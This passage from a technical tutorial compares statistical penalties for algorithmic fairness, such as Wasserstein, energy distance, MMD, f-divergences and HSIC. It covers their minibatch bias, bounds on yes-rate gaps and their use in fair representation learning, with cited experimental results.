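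The second experiment used the Drug dataset of 1,885 survey respondents. The network predicted whether a person had ever used heroin, and the groups were defined by race. It trained for 500 epochs on 1,413 people and was tested on the other 472. Unfairness was measured by the Kolmogorov distance, and each run was repeated ten times.

| Training method | Accuracy and unfairness on the test set | Effect of batch size |
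|---|---|---|
| No penalty | at least 80% accurate, unfairness about 20% | little |
| Energy distance, uncorrected gradients | much less unfair, slightly less accurate | large |
| Energy distance, corrected gradients | accuracy stays high, unfairness low | little |

Training without a penalty was insensitive to batch size, so the sensitivity comes from the penalty and not from small batches training this network badly. Neither experiment included W1, so the size of the problem for W1 in a trained network has to be inferred from the theory.

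Rychener and colleagues give another reason to prefer small batches: memory use grows with the square of the batch size when the program stores every pair. One-dimensional scores don't require this, because the sums of distances, like W1, can be computed from sorted lists. Self-pairs can then be excluded by multiplying the within-group averages by n/(n − 1) and m/(m − 1).

### When the groups are nearly equal

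W1's derivatives do not shrink as the gap between groups closes, so gradient descent can overshoot even without sampling noise. With minibatches, almost every score gets a full-sized gradient in a random direction even when the two groups have identical distributions. The energy distance avoids this because its derivative with respect to a score is roughly 4/n times the gap between the groups' CDFs at that score. For a gap of 2 percentage points, that is 0.08/n, compared with 1/n for W1.

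The random pushes do not cancel out, even in a large sample. Le considers two groups with identical uniform scores and a parameter θ that shifts one group's scores up by max(θ, 0), as a ReLU unit might. The true W1 is max(θ, 0), which is flat for negative θ and has slope 1 for positive θ, so its subgradients at θ = 0 run from 0 to 1. In a sample, the slope just to the right of 0 is the average, over all ranks, of the sign of the gap between partners. As the sample grows, that average approaches a random number that is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, because the gaps at neighbouring ranks tend to have the same sign. If one sample happens to have slightly more low scores than the other, the sign stays the same over a long run of ranks. In half of all samples, the sampled W1 falls as θ rises above zero, while the true W1 rises.

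Bellemare and colleagues prove that the sampled W1 gradient becomes correct as the sample grows, assuming that the two CDFs differ at almost every score. As this example shows, the result can fail without that assumption, although they remark that it only simplifies the proof. At exact parity, the CDFs are the same everywhere and the sampled gradient has no fixed limit.

Le's main theorem shows that the subgradients of the sampled penalty approach those of the true penalty as the sample grows, provided that the cost of moving probability mass and the network's scores are both continuously differentiable and neither grows too fast. With enough data, every sampled subgradient at any parameter setting in a bounded region lies within a small distance ε of a true subgradient at a setting no more than ε away. Le applies this to the prediction loss plus a squared-W2 fairness penalty, with equal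 or unequal group sizes. Any point where gradient descent could come to rest on the sample is then close to a point where it could come to rest on the whole population.

The theorem does not cover W1 because W1 has a corner at equal scores. It also does not cover ReLU networks because their scores have corners as functions of the parameters. Logistic regression and networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid satisfy the conditions.

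Le's second example shows that these exclusions have consequences. Three quarters of each group have uniform scores between 0 and 1, and the other quarter has a score of 6 in the first group and 4 in the second. Raising θ shifts the uniform part of the first group by max(θ, 0) and its cluster at 6 by θ. Near θ = 0, the true W1 has slope 0.25 on the left and 1 on the right, so gradient descent should pass through 0 and keep lowering θ. In a large sample, the slope on the right is instead a random number between −0.5 and 1. In the third of samples where it is negative, the sampled W1 has a small peak at 0 and a dip just to the right of it, where descent can get stuck. Le confirmed the range of slopes in 1,000 simulated samples of 10,000 points each.

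The dip becomes narrower and shallower as the sample grows, in proportion to 1/√n, so an ordinary step size would often jump over it. The dip is also specific to one sample. If the developer draws a fresh minibatch at every step, the slope on the right averages 0.25 and descent continues to the left, at least in this example, though Le leaves open whether minibatches help in general. The example also depends on a large part of the two distributions being exactly equal and a ReLU corner lying at exactly that point, which is an unusual coincidence in a network with thousands of parameters.

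The examples require exactly equal groups, and a strong W1 penalty drives training towards that condition because W1 can reach it at a finite λ. The random signs do not depend on a ReLU corner, and in practice they are probably the larger problem because they add noise to every step near parity.

### Remedies

Larger batches reduce the W1 bias, but halving it takes four times as many people per batch. Sorting is fast enough for large batches, though there are then fewer training steps in each pass over the data. If the dataset has a few thousand people, the developer can compute the penalty on all of them. This removes the minibatch error but not the overstatement that arises because the dataset is itself a sample.

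Balanced sampling draws equal numbers from both groups. With a 10% minority, this lowers the expected W1 between groups with the same uniform distribution from 0.19 to 0.11 in a batch of 32, and from 0.065 to 0.039 in a batch of 256. An unbalanced batch would have to be 2.8 times as large to give the same reduction. The prediction loss then needs weights of 0.2 for minority members and 1.8 for majority members, or the network will train as if the minority were half the population. Each minority member also appears nine times as often as a majority member, so the network may memorize minority records.

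**Remembered scores** come from people in earlier minibatches. The developer keeps the last few thousand scores from each group, estimates the two CDFs from them, and uses the current minibatch only to compute gradients. Someone in group A gets a derivative of +1/n if B's remembered CDF is higher at their score and −1/n if A's is higher. For someone in group B, the signs are reversed and the size is 1/m. In IPM terms, this fixes the test function before looking at the new sample. Bińkowski and colleagues show that the gradient is unbiased for any such fixed function. The function can still be wrong, because it comes from a finite sample and because the scores change as the network learns. They also show that it needs regular updating, using an example where one group scores 0, the other scores q > 0, and the test function stays f(s) = s. Gradient descent then moves q past the correct value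 of 0 and never stops. Jiang and colleagues use a similar method that computes targets once from all the scores, but a fixed target distribution does not have this problem.

**Squared W2** has a gradient that fades as the groups approach each other, and Le's theorem covers it for smooth networks. Its minibatch estimate is still biased. When both groups have the same uniform score distribution, the true value is 0, but the expected estimate is about (1/n + 1/m)/6, or 0.007 in a batch of 256 with a 10% minority. This bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the batch size, while W1's shrinks only with its square root. The advantage over W1 depends on the scores being spread out. If every score is 0 or 1, squaring the distances changes nothing, so squared W2 equals W1 and has the same bias that Bellemare and colleagues found. A very confident classifier comes close to this case. The energy distance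 without self-pairs remains unbiased with 0 or 1 scores, as long as each group has at least two people in the batch.

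## Choosing between Wasserstein, kernel and information-based penalties

The choice depends partly on how biased a penalty's estimates are in small batches, what a small penalty guarantees at the worst decision threshold, whether the penalty has a bandwidth to tune, and whether it works for attributes such as age that don't divide people into groups.

### What a small value guarantees

For scores between 0 and 1, four of the distances always come in the same order:

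$$W_2^2 \;\le\; W_1 \;\le\; \text{Kolmogorov} \;\le\; \text{total variation}$$

In the running example, the values are 0.01, 0.1, 0.25 and 1. The first inequality is a special case of a bound in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018). It holds because no score moves by more than 1, so squaring a movement cannot make it larger. The other two inequalities are familiar from the comparison of generators. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (2002) collects bounds of this kind for ten distances in one diagram.

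None of the inequalities can be reversed, even with a constant factor. The earlier groups at 0.49 and 0.51 have a W1 of 0.02 and a Kolmogorov distance of 1. For the last inequality, if 100 people in each group alternate along the scale, with A at 0.005, 0.015 and so on, and B at 0.010, 0.020 and so on, the Kolmogorov distance is 0.01, but total variation is 1 because the groups share no scores.

With an extra assumption about the scores, W1 can bound the yes-rate gap. Suppose a scorecard gives only whole points out of 100, so that different scores are at least 0.01 apart on a 0-to-1 scale. Turning one group's distribution into the other's means moving a share of people at least equal to the total variation, each by at least 0.01. The total variation is therefore at most 100 times W1, and so is the yes-rate gap at every threshold.

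For smoothly spread scores, the earlier bound for W1 assumes that one group's density is at most C. The same argument gives bounds for two other penalties. If K is the largest yes-rate gap and E the energy distance, then

$$K^2 \le 2C\,W_1, \qquad K^3 \le 3C^2\,W_2^2, \qquad K^3 \le \tfrac32\,C\,E$$

With C = 2, meaning that no stretch of scores holds more than twice its share under an even spread, each penalty has to fall below these values to rule out a given gap:

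| Gap to rule out | W1 | Squared W2 | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.010 | 0.00067 | 0.0027 |
| 10 points | 0.0025 | 0.00008 | 0.00033 |

These targets are hard to verify because, on a test set the size of the census one, W1 between identical groups averages about 0.006, already above the target for a 10-point gap. The Kolmogorov distance between identical groups averages only about 1.6 points at that size. A developer who wants a guarantee at the worst threshold should therefore measure the Kolmogorov distance directly, whichever penalty was used in training.

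Information-based measures bound the yes-rate gap without a density limit. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in natural-log units. A KL of 0.02 therefore rules out any yes-rate gap above 10 percentage points. Applying the inequality to each group and their equal mixture bounds the total variation between the groups by √(2·JS), where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

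Sriperumbudur and colleagues use such inequalities in the opposite direction. The total variation between two samples does not converge to the true value as the samples grow, so they derive lower bounds on it from W1 and the MMD, whose sample estimates do converge. For scores between 0 and 1, a W1 of 0.1 means that total variation is at least 0.1 and KL at least 0.02.

### Why only total variation is in both families

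The proof by Sriperumbudur and colleagues that the two families share only total variation starts from the fact that every IPM is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. An f-divergence, which averages some function of the ratio between two densities, does so only if that function consists of two straight lines that meet where the ratio is 1, and every such divergence is a multiple of total variation. (The trivial cases are a distance that is always zero and one that is infinite unless the distributions are equal.)

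Suppose half of each group gets a yes. Replacing a random 10% of group B with people who all get a yes raises B's yes rate to 55%, and replacing 20% raises it to 60%.

| Share of B replaced | Total variation | KL of B from A |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.0050 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.0201 |

Every IPM grows in proportion to the replaced share, so doubling the share doubles the IPM but quadruples KL, which behaves like a squared distance near parity. KL's gradient therefore approaches zero as the groups come together, as do the gradients of squared W2 and the energy distance. Penalties of this kind reduce the gap but do not usually close it at a finite λ.

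The families also differ in whether they account for the distance between scores. An f-divergence compares densities one score at a time, so its value is the same whether two scores are 0.01 or 0.5 apart. It therefore doesn't depend on the scale of the score, but it is also flat when two samples have no scores in common.

### The bandwidth of a kernel

A Gaussian kernel treats two scores as similar if they lie within about one bandwidth σ of each other. The table shows the MMD for the running example. The third column shows it after each of group B's scores has moved halfway to its partner in A, which reduces W1 from 0.1 to 0.05. The last column shows the derivative of the squared MMD with respect to the score of 0.2 in group A.

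| Bandwidth σ | MMD | MMD with every gap halved | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.352 | 0.204 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.000001 |

At σ = 0.01, every score is similar only to itself. Each group's four self-pairs contribute 4/16 in total, so the squared MMD is 0.5 for any two lists of four well-separated scores. Without self-pairs, it would be 0. Neither value changes when the scores move a little, so there is no gradient.

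Larger batches help. If 171 men's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about three of them lie within 0.01 of any given woman's score, so the gradient is noisy instead of zero.

At σ = 10, the kernel is almost exactly 1 − (s − s′)²/(2σ²), and the MMD is approximately the gap in means divided by σ. The means are equal here, so the MMD is close to zero. If the means differed, raising λ would restore the signal, but the penalty would in effect compare only the means and miss other differences between the distributions. At σ = 0.1, gradient descent moves all eight scores towards the scores that W1 pairs them with.

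Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, varied the bandwidth l of an MMD penalty in a small network trained on census income data, using three values of λ. Their kernel is exp(−(s − s′)²/l²), so l is √2 times σ. Accuracy fell slightly as l went from 10 to 0.1 and then dropped sharply. The gap in false positive rates was smallest at intermediate values, and l between 0.1 and 0.5 gave the best compromise.

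This range is close to the standard deviation of the scores, which Prost and colleagues suggest as a general rule for setting the bandwidth. The evidence comes from one dataset, but the rule agrees with the arithmetic above. A Laplace kernel, exp(−|s − s′|/l), gave similar results, so the bandwidth seems to matter more than the kernel's shape. Log-odds usually spread over several units, so a bandwidth that suits probabilities is too narrow for them.

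The energy distance has no bandwidth because it combines all of them. For any two lists of scores,

$$E \;=\; \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\int_0^\infty \mathrm{MMD}_\sigma^2\; d\sigma$$

The energy distance is about 0.8 times the integral of the squared Gaussian-kernel MMD over all bandwidths σ. Some of those bandwidths are always comparable to the distance between the groups, so the gradient does not disappear when the groups are far apart.

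### Making f-divergences usable

Scores are one-dimensional, so their densities are fairly easy to estimate. The developer replaces each score with a normal curve of standard deviation h, averages the curves within each group, and computes the divergence on a grid of scores. Every step is differentiable. In the running example, the total variation between the smoothed curves is 0.98 with h = 0.02, 0.24 with h = 0.1 and 0.01 with h = 1.

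A Gaussian MMD has the same bandwidth problem because it is, up to a constant factor, the L2 distance between two density curves smoothed with h = σ/√2. Smoothing also weakens the guarantee at the worst threshold, because the guarantee then applies to scores with random noise added. At h = 0.1, the smoothed total variation is 0.24, slightly below the real 25-point gap in yes rates.

Two simpler approaches fit a normal distribution or a histogram to each group's log-odds and penalise the KL divergence in both directions. Chung, Chiu and colleagues (2024) criticise both in *Toward Fairness via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization on Logits Space*. The normal fit compares only means and variances. This is enough for the running example, where the variances are 0.05 and 0.10. But it doesn't distinguish a group scoring 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7 from one scoring 0.217, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.783, although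 their yes rates at a threshold of 0.6 are 50% and 25%. For histograms, the best bin width depends on the density and the sample size, so no single choice is reliable.

Chung and colleagues compared these penalties on photographs of celebrities, with a network that predicted whether a face was labelled attractive and with sex as the group. The table shows their measure of the equalized odds gap:

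| Penalty | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 82.6% |
| KL between fitted normal curves | 18.6 | 82.5% |
| KL between histograms | 16.7 | 81.2% |
| MMD on log-odds | 2.5 | 80.8% |

The MMD penalty did much better on fairness but also reduced accuracy the most, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger setting of λ. The comparison doesn't include a smooth density estimate with a well-chosen bandwidth, which would be a stronger alternative. In *AdapFair*, Huang, Tang and Chang (2024) also preferred a Wasserstein penalty to the KL loss of an earlier method, which they call less robust. They compute the penalty with the Sinkhorn approximation, a general transport solver whose smoothing strength has to be tuned, but when each person has a single score, sorting gives the exact value.

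**Unbiased minibatches.** Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn (2023), in *f-FERM*, removed the minibatch bias from f-divergence penalties. The difficulty is that the divergence applies a curved function to averages, so an average over batches does not equal the value for the whole dataset. Any convex curve, however, is the upper envelope of its tangent lines. For each pair of predicted class j and group k, the method introduces a number A_jk that selects a tangent line, and replaces the penalty with

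$$\max_A \sum_{j,k}\Big[A_{jk}\,P(j,k) \;-\; f^*(A_{jk})\,P(j)\,P(k)\Big]$$

P(j, k) is the average predicted probability of class j among members of group k, multiplied by that group's share of the population, and f* determines the intercepts of the tangent lines. For fixed A, the expression is a sum over people, so a minibatch gives an unbiased estimate of it. Training alternates between a descent step on the network and an ascent step on A.

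Baharlouei and colleagues prove that their method converges for any batch size, even a single person. On census income data with four groups defined by sex and race, it performed consistently from full batches down to batches of two, while rival methods deteriorated. None of the six divergences they tried was best everywhere, so they suggest tuning the choice.

The method is limited for strong demographic parity because it uses *average* class probabilities. With two classes, these are the groups' mean scores, so the penalty is zero for the running example. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021), which builds unbiased gradients for a chi-squared measure, also works with average probabilities. A developer could probably extend either method to whole distributions by treating narrow bands of scores as the classes, with soft edges to preserve the gradient, but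 would again have to choose the band width.

**A normalised kernel measure.** Liu and colleagues proposed the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, which combines the same three kernel averages as the squared MMD but takes logarithms first:

$$\log \mathbb E\,k(a,a') + \log \mathbb E\,k(b,b') - 2\log \mathbb E\,k(a,b)$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence measures the angle between the vectors that represent the two groups in the kernel's function space. It ignores the vectors' lengths, which makes it less sensitive to differences in scale. For the running example with σ = 0.1, it is 0.48. Its proponents argue for it partly because it never exceeds KL between normal distributions, which they describe as a tighter bound. This is weak support, because half of KL never exceeds KL either, and a smaller value is useful only if it still limits the gap in yes rates.

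The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence limits that gap poorly when many people have nearly the same score, as often happens with confident classifiers. Suppose half of each group scores between 0 and 0.01. The remaining scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6 in group A and from 0.6 to 1 in group B. At a threshold of 0.6, half of B gets a yes and nobody in A does. The divergence between the two densities is only 0.05, because the shared spike near 0 dominates all three averages.

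### Attributes that are not groups

A developer can cut numerical attributes such as age, income or a neighbourhood's share of minority residents into bands and compare the bands. But the result depends on the cuts, and narrow bands contain few people. The alternative is to penalise dependence between the score S and the attribute Z. Del Barrio and colleagues define parity as independence of the prediction from the attribute, whether the attribute is discrete or continuous.

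A score can depend on age even when the correlation between them is zero. Suppose equal numbers of people are aged 25, 45 and 65, and they score 0.3, 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. Age determines the score exactly, but the correlation is zero because the score rises and then falls by the same amount. Three measures detect this kind of dependence.

**Mutual information** is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of S and Z and the distribution they would have if they were independent. In the age example it is 0.64. For two groups of equal size it equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the groups, so it is also flat on raw samples and needs the same smoothing.

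**The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC)** is a squared MMD between the same two distributions. It needs one kernel k for scores and another, l, for attributes:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\mathbb E\,k(s,s')\,l(z,z')+\mathbb E\,k(s,s')\;\mathbb E\,l(z,z')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(s,s')\,l(z,z'')$$

In the last term, s and z belong to one person, s′ to a second and z″ to a third. The developer must now choose two bandwidths. For two groups, with l equal to 1 for people in the same group and 0 otherwise, HSIC reduces to 2p²(1 − p)² times the squared MMD, where p is one group's share of the population. With a 10% minority, this factor is about an eighth of its value for equal groups, so a developer who switches from MMD to HSIC without raising λ weakens the penalty for small minorities. On the celebrity photographs, HSIC left an equalized odds gap of 19.4. The λ used there may have been too small, because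 the groups were unequal in size and the two kernels also affect the size of HSIC.

**Maximal correlation** is the largest correlation between any function of the score and any function of the attribute. It is 1 in the age example, using the distance from age 45 as the function of age. Like an IPM, it takes the largest value over a set of functions, and it has the same weakness as total variation. If everyone in a minibatch has a different score and a different age, some pair of functions always correlates perfectly, so the developer has to restrict the functions, for instance to smooth curves or a small network. Baharlouei and colleagues show that the f-divergences they use either cover this measure or bound it from above, and that they allow small batches, which maximal correlation does not readily allow.

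### Matching the penalty to the task

When each person has one score and there are two groups, the energy distance is the safest default in small batches, because its gradients are unbiased and only λ needs tuning. W1 is preferable when the penalty uses thousands of scores at once, when the developer wants exact equality at a finite λ, or when the result must be readable in units of the score. A Gaussian MMD adds a bandwidth to tune and offers no clear gain on a single score. The f-divergences suit outputs that are unordered categories with no meaningful distance between them.

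Computation time rarely decides the choice of penalty when training on minibatches, because a batch of 256 has only about 65,000 pairs. Full datasets have far more. Rychener and colleagues compared the energy distance with a Sinkhorn penalty on three datasets. The areas under the curves of accuracy against unfairness were almost equal (0.823 and 0.825 on the drug survey, for example). Training took 7 to 10 seconds with the energy distance and 217 to 2,299 seconds with the Sinkhorn penalty. The Sinkhorn penalty also ran out of memory on the census data. The two methods used different optimisers, so the choice of distance does not explain all of the difference in training time.

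In the table, C is a limit on one group's density, and "smoothed" means after replacing each score with a normal curve.

| Penalty | Gradient when samples share no scores | Unbiased minibatch gradient | Cost for n scores | To tune besides λ | Depends on score scale | Largest yes-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | yes, constant size | no | n log n | step-size schedule | yes | √(2C·W1) |
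| Squared W2 | yes, fades with the gap | no, but less biased for spread-out scores | n log n | nothing | yes | ∛(3C²·W2²) |
| Energy distance | yes | yes, without self-pairs | n log n | nothing | yes | ∛(1.5·C·E) |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel | only within a few bandwidths | yes, without self-pairs | n² | bandwidth | yes | no simple bound |
| Kolmogorov | no | no | n log n | nothing | no | the distance itself |
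| Total variation | only if smoothed | for average class probabilities, with *f-FERM* | n per grid point | bandwidth | only if smoothed | total variation (of smoothed scores) |
| Kullback-Leibler | only if smoothed | for average class probabilities, with *f-FERM* | n per grid point | bandwidth | only if smoothed | √(KL/2) (of smoothed scores) |
| Jensen-Shannon | only if smoothed | for average class probabilities, with *f-FERM* | n per grid point | bandwidth | only if smoothed | √(2·JS) (of smoothed scores) |

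## Penalties on hidden representations, from tabular encoders to language models

A penalty on scores applies to only one model, so a bank that later trains a second model on the same customers, to predict fraud instead of default, has to apply the penalty again. The alternative is to split the network into an encoder and a head. The encoder turns each person's data into a list of numbers z, the hidden representation, and the head, a small predictor, turns z into a score. If z has the same distribution in both groups, every head that uses only z gives both groups the same score distribution, whatever it predicts. One team can then train the encoder, and other teams can build heads on it without knowing anyone's group.

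### What a later predictor inherits

In practice the two distributions are only close. The definition of an IPM shows what a head g inherits in that case. If the generator 𝓕 contains g, then g is one of the functions over which the IPM takes its maximum, so

$$\big|\mathbb E_A\, g(Z)-\mathbb E_B\, g(Z)\big|\;\le\;\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb E_A f(Z)-\mathbb E_B f(Z)\big|\;=\;D_{\mathcal F}(Z)$$

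The gap in mean scores is therefore at most the IPM between the representations. W1 controls the whole score distribution. Suppose the head has slope at most L, so that moving z by a distance δ changes the score by at most Lδ. For any f with slope at most 1, f(g(z))/L also has slope at most 1, which gives

$$W_1(\text{scores})\;\le\;L\cdot W_1(\text{representations})$$

If the density of one group's scores is at most C, as before, then the largest yes-rate gap is at most √(2CL·W1). Zhao (2021) proves a slightly weaker bound, 2√(CL·W1), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*. For L = 1, C = 2 and a W1 of 0.01 between the representations, the two bounds are 20 and 28 percentage points.

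The slope limit matters because, without it, training can shrink the penalty without making the scores any fairer. If the encoder divides every z by 10 and the head multiplies by 10, the scores stay the same, but W1 between the representations falls to a tenth. A small W1 therefore guarantees little about the scores if the head can be arbitrarily steep.

As with scores, giving everyone the same z would make the distance zero, so the training loss needs a second term that rewards keeping information in z. In supervised training, this is the prediction loss of a head trained together with the encoder. In unsupervised training, which needs no labels, it is a reconstruction loss that measures how well a second network, the decoder, recovers the original data from z.

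### Distances in many dimensions

Vectors have no natural order, so sorting no longer gives W1. Sorting each coordinate separately doesn't work either, because it can miss differences between the groups. Suppose z has two coordinates. Half of group A is at (−0.5, −0.5) and half at (0.5, 0.5), while half of group B is at (−0.5, 0.5) and half at (0.5, −0.5). Each coordinate has the same distribution in both groups, but a head that multiplies the coordinates can identify everyone's group.

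Estimating W1 from samples also becomes much harder in high dimensions. Park and colleagues quote error rates of about n^(−1/2) for one dimension and n^(−1/(d+1)) for d dimensions. With 60 dimensions, halving the error takes about a billion billion times as many people. This is because people are far apart in high dimensions. If z consists of 50 independent standard normal numbers, two random people are about 10 apart, and a person's nearest neighbour in a batch of 256 is more than 7 away. W1 between two such batches from the *same* distribution is therefore above 7. Shifting one group by 1 in one coordinate raises the true W1 from 0 to 1, but raises the batch estimate by about 0.1 or less.

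**Critic networks** avoid the transport problem by searching for the test function. A second network, the critic, takes z and outputs a number. Training alternates between two kinds of step:

1. With the encoder fixed, gradient ascent adjusts the critic to increase the difference between its average outputs for the two groups.
2. With the critic fixed, gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the head to reduce the prediction loss plus a weight times that difference.

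If the critic's slope is at most 1, the difference is a lower bound on W1. Zhao limits the slope by clipping the critic's weights to a small interval after each update. Zhao also clips the head's weights, because the parity bound requires a limit on the head's slope too. Clipping keeps the slope finite but doesn't set it to 1, so the scale of the measured difference is unknown.

Zhao tested this on law school records, using a network with three hidden layers. Without a penalty, the Kolmogorov distance between the groups' predictions was 0.296. It fell to 0.116 with a penalty weight of 1 and to 0.048 with a penalty weight of 10, while the overall error barely changed (0.034, 0.030 and 0.035). These are averages of five runs, and at a penalty weight of 10 the standard deviation of the distance was 0.059, more than the average. Zhao suggests that clipping the head's weights explains the lower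 error at a penalty weight of 1. If so, clipping may also explain some of the fall in the distance, since the unpenalised network had no clipping.

A small difference does not prove that the groups are alike, because the critic may be weak. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) argues that a good critic is extremely hard to find, because the distributions keep changing in response to it. The paper also states that no fairness guarantee is possible unless the distance is exactly zero. This is too strong, because the inequality above holds at any distance for heads inside the generator. But the inequality requires the true maximum, and training a critic gives only the best value found. The paper instead considers only logistic regression, for which a second-moment statistic bounds how well the representation predicts.

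**Entropy-regularised transport** keeps the transport plan but makes it easier to compute. The program adds a penalty, with weight σ, on plans that concentrate on a few pairs. It starts from a table with an entry exp(−distance/σ) for each pair of people, and rescales the rows and columns in turn until they have the right totals. This is the Sinkhorn algorithm. The smoothing has a side effect, because the cost of moving a group onto itself is no longer zero. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this:

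$$S_\sigma(A,B)=OT_\sigma(A,B)-\tfrac12\,OT_\sigma(A,A)-\tfrac12\,OT_\sigma(B,B)$$

*SIDDA* (2025) uses the Sinkhorn divergence to align an image classifier's features across two data sources. It notes that the divergence approaches exact transport as σ shrinks and an MMD as σ grows. With ordinary distances, the limit for large σ is half the energy distance. With squared distances, it is the squared gap between the groups' mean representations, so a large σ would make the penalty insensitive to any other difference between the groups. *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* (2018) proves that the divergence is positive and convex and that it detects convergence of one distribution to another. In a 2020 paper that Rychener and colleagues cite, Oneto, Donini and colleagues used both Sinkhorn divergences and the MMD to learn fair representations.

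To compute a **sliced Wasserstein distance**, the program projects every z onto many random directions, computes the one-dimensional distance along each by sorting, and averages the results. *Learning with Differentially Private (Sliced) Wasserstein Gradients* (2025) adds this distance as a penalty to the reconstruction loss of an encoder with a two-dimensional representation. The encoder is trained under differential privacy, which uses random noise in each training step to limit what the model reveals about any one person. Two dimensions are an easy case. If the groups differ by a shift of 1 along a single direction, the average distance over random directions is 0.64 in two dimensions, 0.11 in 50 and 0.02 in 2,048. In high dimensions, the penalty therefore needs a much larger λ, and a few dozen random directions may all miss most of the difference.

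*MMD-B-Fair* (Deka, 2022) trains the encoder without an adversary, so that a kernel test based on the MMD cannot tell the groups apart. It minimises the test's power, which is the probability of detecting a difference. Power depends on the test's threshold, which changes with the representation in a complicated way. *MMD-B-Fair* uses tests that compute the MMD on separate blocks of data and average the results, because the average has a simple approximate distribution.

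For the four-point example, the distances are:

| Distance between the representations | Value |
|---|---|
| W1 of each coordinate separately | 0 |
| W1 | 1 |
| Sinkhorn divergence, very large σ | 0.29 |
| Sliced W1 | 0.37 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 | 0.39 |
| Sigmoid IPM | 0.50 |
| ReLU IPM | 0.35 |

### One unit in place of a critic

The last two rows come from a simpler idea, which is to shrink the critic to a single unit. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*, propose the sigmoid IPM, whose test functions are

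$$f(z)=\operatorname{sigmoid}(\theta\cdot z+\mu)$$

for every vector θ and number μ. The critic then has one weight per coordinate plus a constant, and nobody has to choose an architecture. Kim and colleagues prove that the distance is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

The sigmoid IPM is the largest yes-rate gap that any linear classifier on z can produce, at any threshold. A sigmoid with very large θ is almost a step that splits the space along a flat boundary, and every sigmoid is an average of such steps, so no sigmoid can produce a larger gap than the best step. For a single score, the sigmoid IPM is the Kolmogorov distance. In the four-point example it is 0.5, because a linear classifier can give a yes to half of group A and to nobody in group B.

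Nonlinear heads can do worse, as the head that multiplies the coordinates shows with a gap of 100 points. Kim and colleagues prove two bounds for them, on the gap between the groups' average of any fixed power of the score, such as the mean score or mean squared score:

- For infinitely differentiable heads whose derivatives do not grow too fast, the gap is at most a constant times the IPM. This includes kernel methods with a Gaussian kernel.
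- For heads that a network with one hidden layer approximates well, it is at most a constant times the cube root of the IPM. Halving this bound requires an IPM eight times smaller.

The theorems don't give the constants, so a developer can't convert a measured IPM into percentage points. The bounds also apply to averages of powers of the score and don't directly limit the yes-rate gap.

Their experiments compared the method with LAFTR, an adversarial method that Madras and colleagues published in 2018. In the unsupervised experiments, the researchers trained the encoder only to reconstruct the data, then froze it and trained a separate head for each task. The table gives accuracy and the yes-rate gap for heads on medical insurance records (grouped by age above or below 70), US census data, and Wikipedia comments represented by embeddings from BERT, a 2018 language model.

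| Task | No penalty | LAFTR | Sigmoid IPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 71.6%, gap 13.5 | 69.4%, gap 2.7 | 69.5%, gap 1.7 |
| Toxicity of comments | 80.2%, gap 4.2 | 79.0%, gap 2.1 | 79.0%, gap 1.3 |
| Insurance claim category MSC2A3 | 66.5%, gap 11.0 | 64.2%, gap 10.3 | 64.6%, gap 5.5 |
| Insurance claim category NEUMENT | 75.9%, gap 30.2 | 73.0%, gap 17.0 | 72.8%, gap 13.8 |

The sigmoid IPM left a smaller gap at about the same accuracy in every case. On the last task the gap was still 13.8 points, so matching representations this way did not come close to parity on a task closely related to age. The sigmoid IPM was also more stable to train. With the Adam optimiser, its results varied much less with the learning rate than LAFTR's.

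Park and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a ReLU. Their test functions are max(θ·z + μ, 0), where θ has length 1, μ lies between −1 and 1, and every z lies within distance 1 of the origin. To compute the distance, they start from several random choices of θ and μ, because a single search often gets stuck. They improve each choice by gradient ascent, keeping θ at length 1, and take the largest gap. The sampling error shrinks like 1/√n whatever the dimension d, compared with n^(−1/(d+1)) for W1.

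For a linear head of slope 1, the gap in mean scores is at most the ReLU IPM, because θ·z + 1 is never negative in this region and is therefore a test function. For other heads, the bound depends on their smoothness β, which is roughly the number of derivatives bounded by a fixed constant. If β exceeds (d + 3)/2, the gap is at most a constant times the ReLU IPM. For smaller β, it is at most a constant times the IPM raised to the power 2β/(d + 3).

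| Dimensions of z | Smoothness needed for a proportional bound | An IPM of 0.001 becomes, for β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 26.5 | 0.77 |

The last column omits the unknown constant. A head that is a ReLU network has corners, so β is 1, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a 50-dimensional representation. Sigmoid heads are infinitely smooth, so the proportional bound applies to them if their derivatives stay within the limits.

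Park and colleagues tested linear, sigmoid and ReLU heads on three tabular datasets. Their method matched or slightly beat the sigmoid IPM, LAFTR, MMD-B-Fair and a critic with one hidden layer. Its lead on the crime dataset was small. MMD-B-Fair had difficulty reducing the gap below a certain level. The ReLU heads did well even though the theory barely covers them, so the experiments support the method more than its theoretical guarantee.

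### Many groups and continuous attributes

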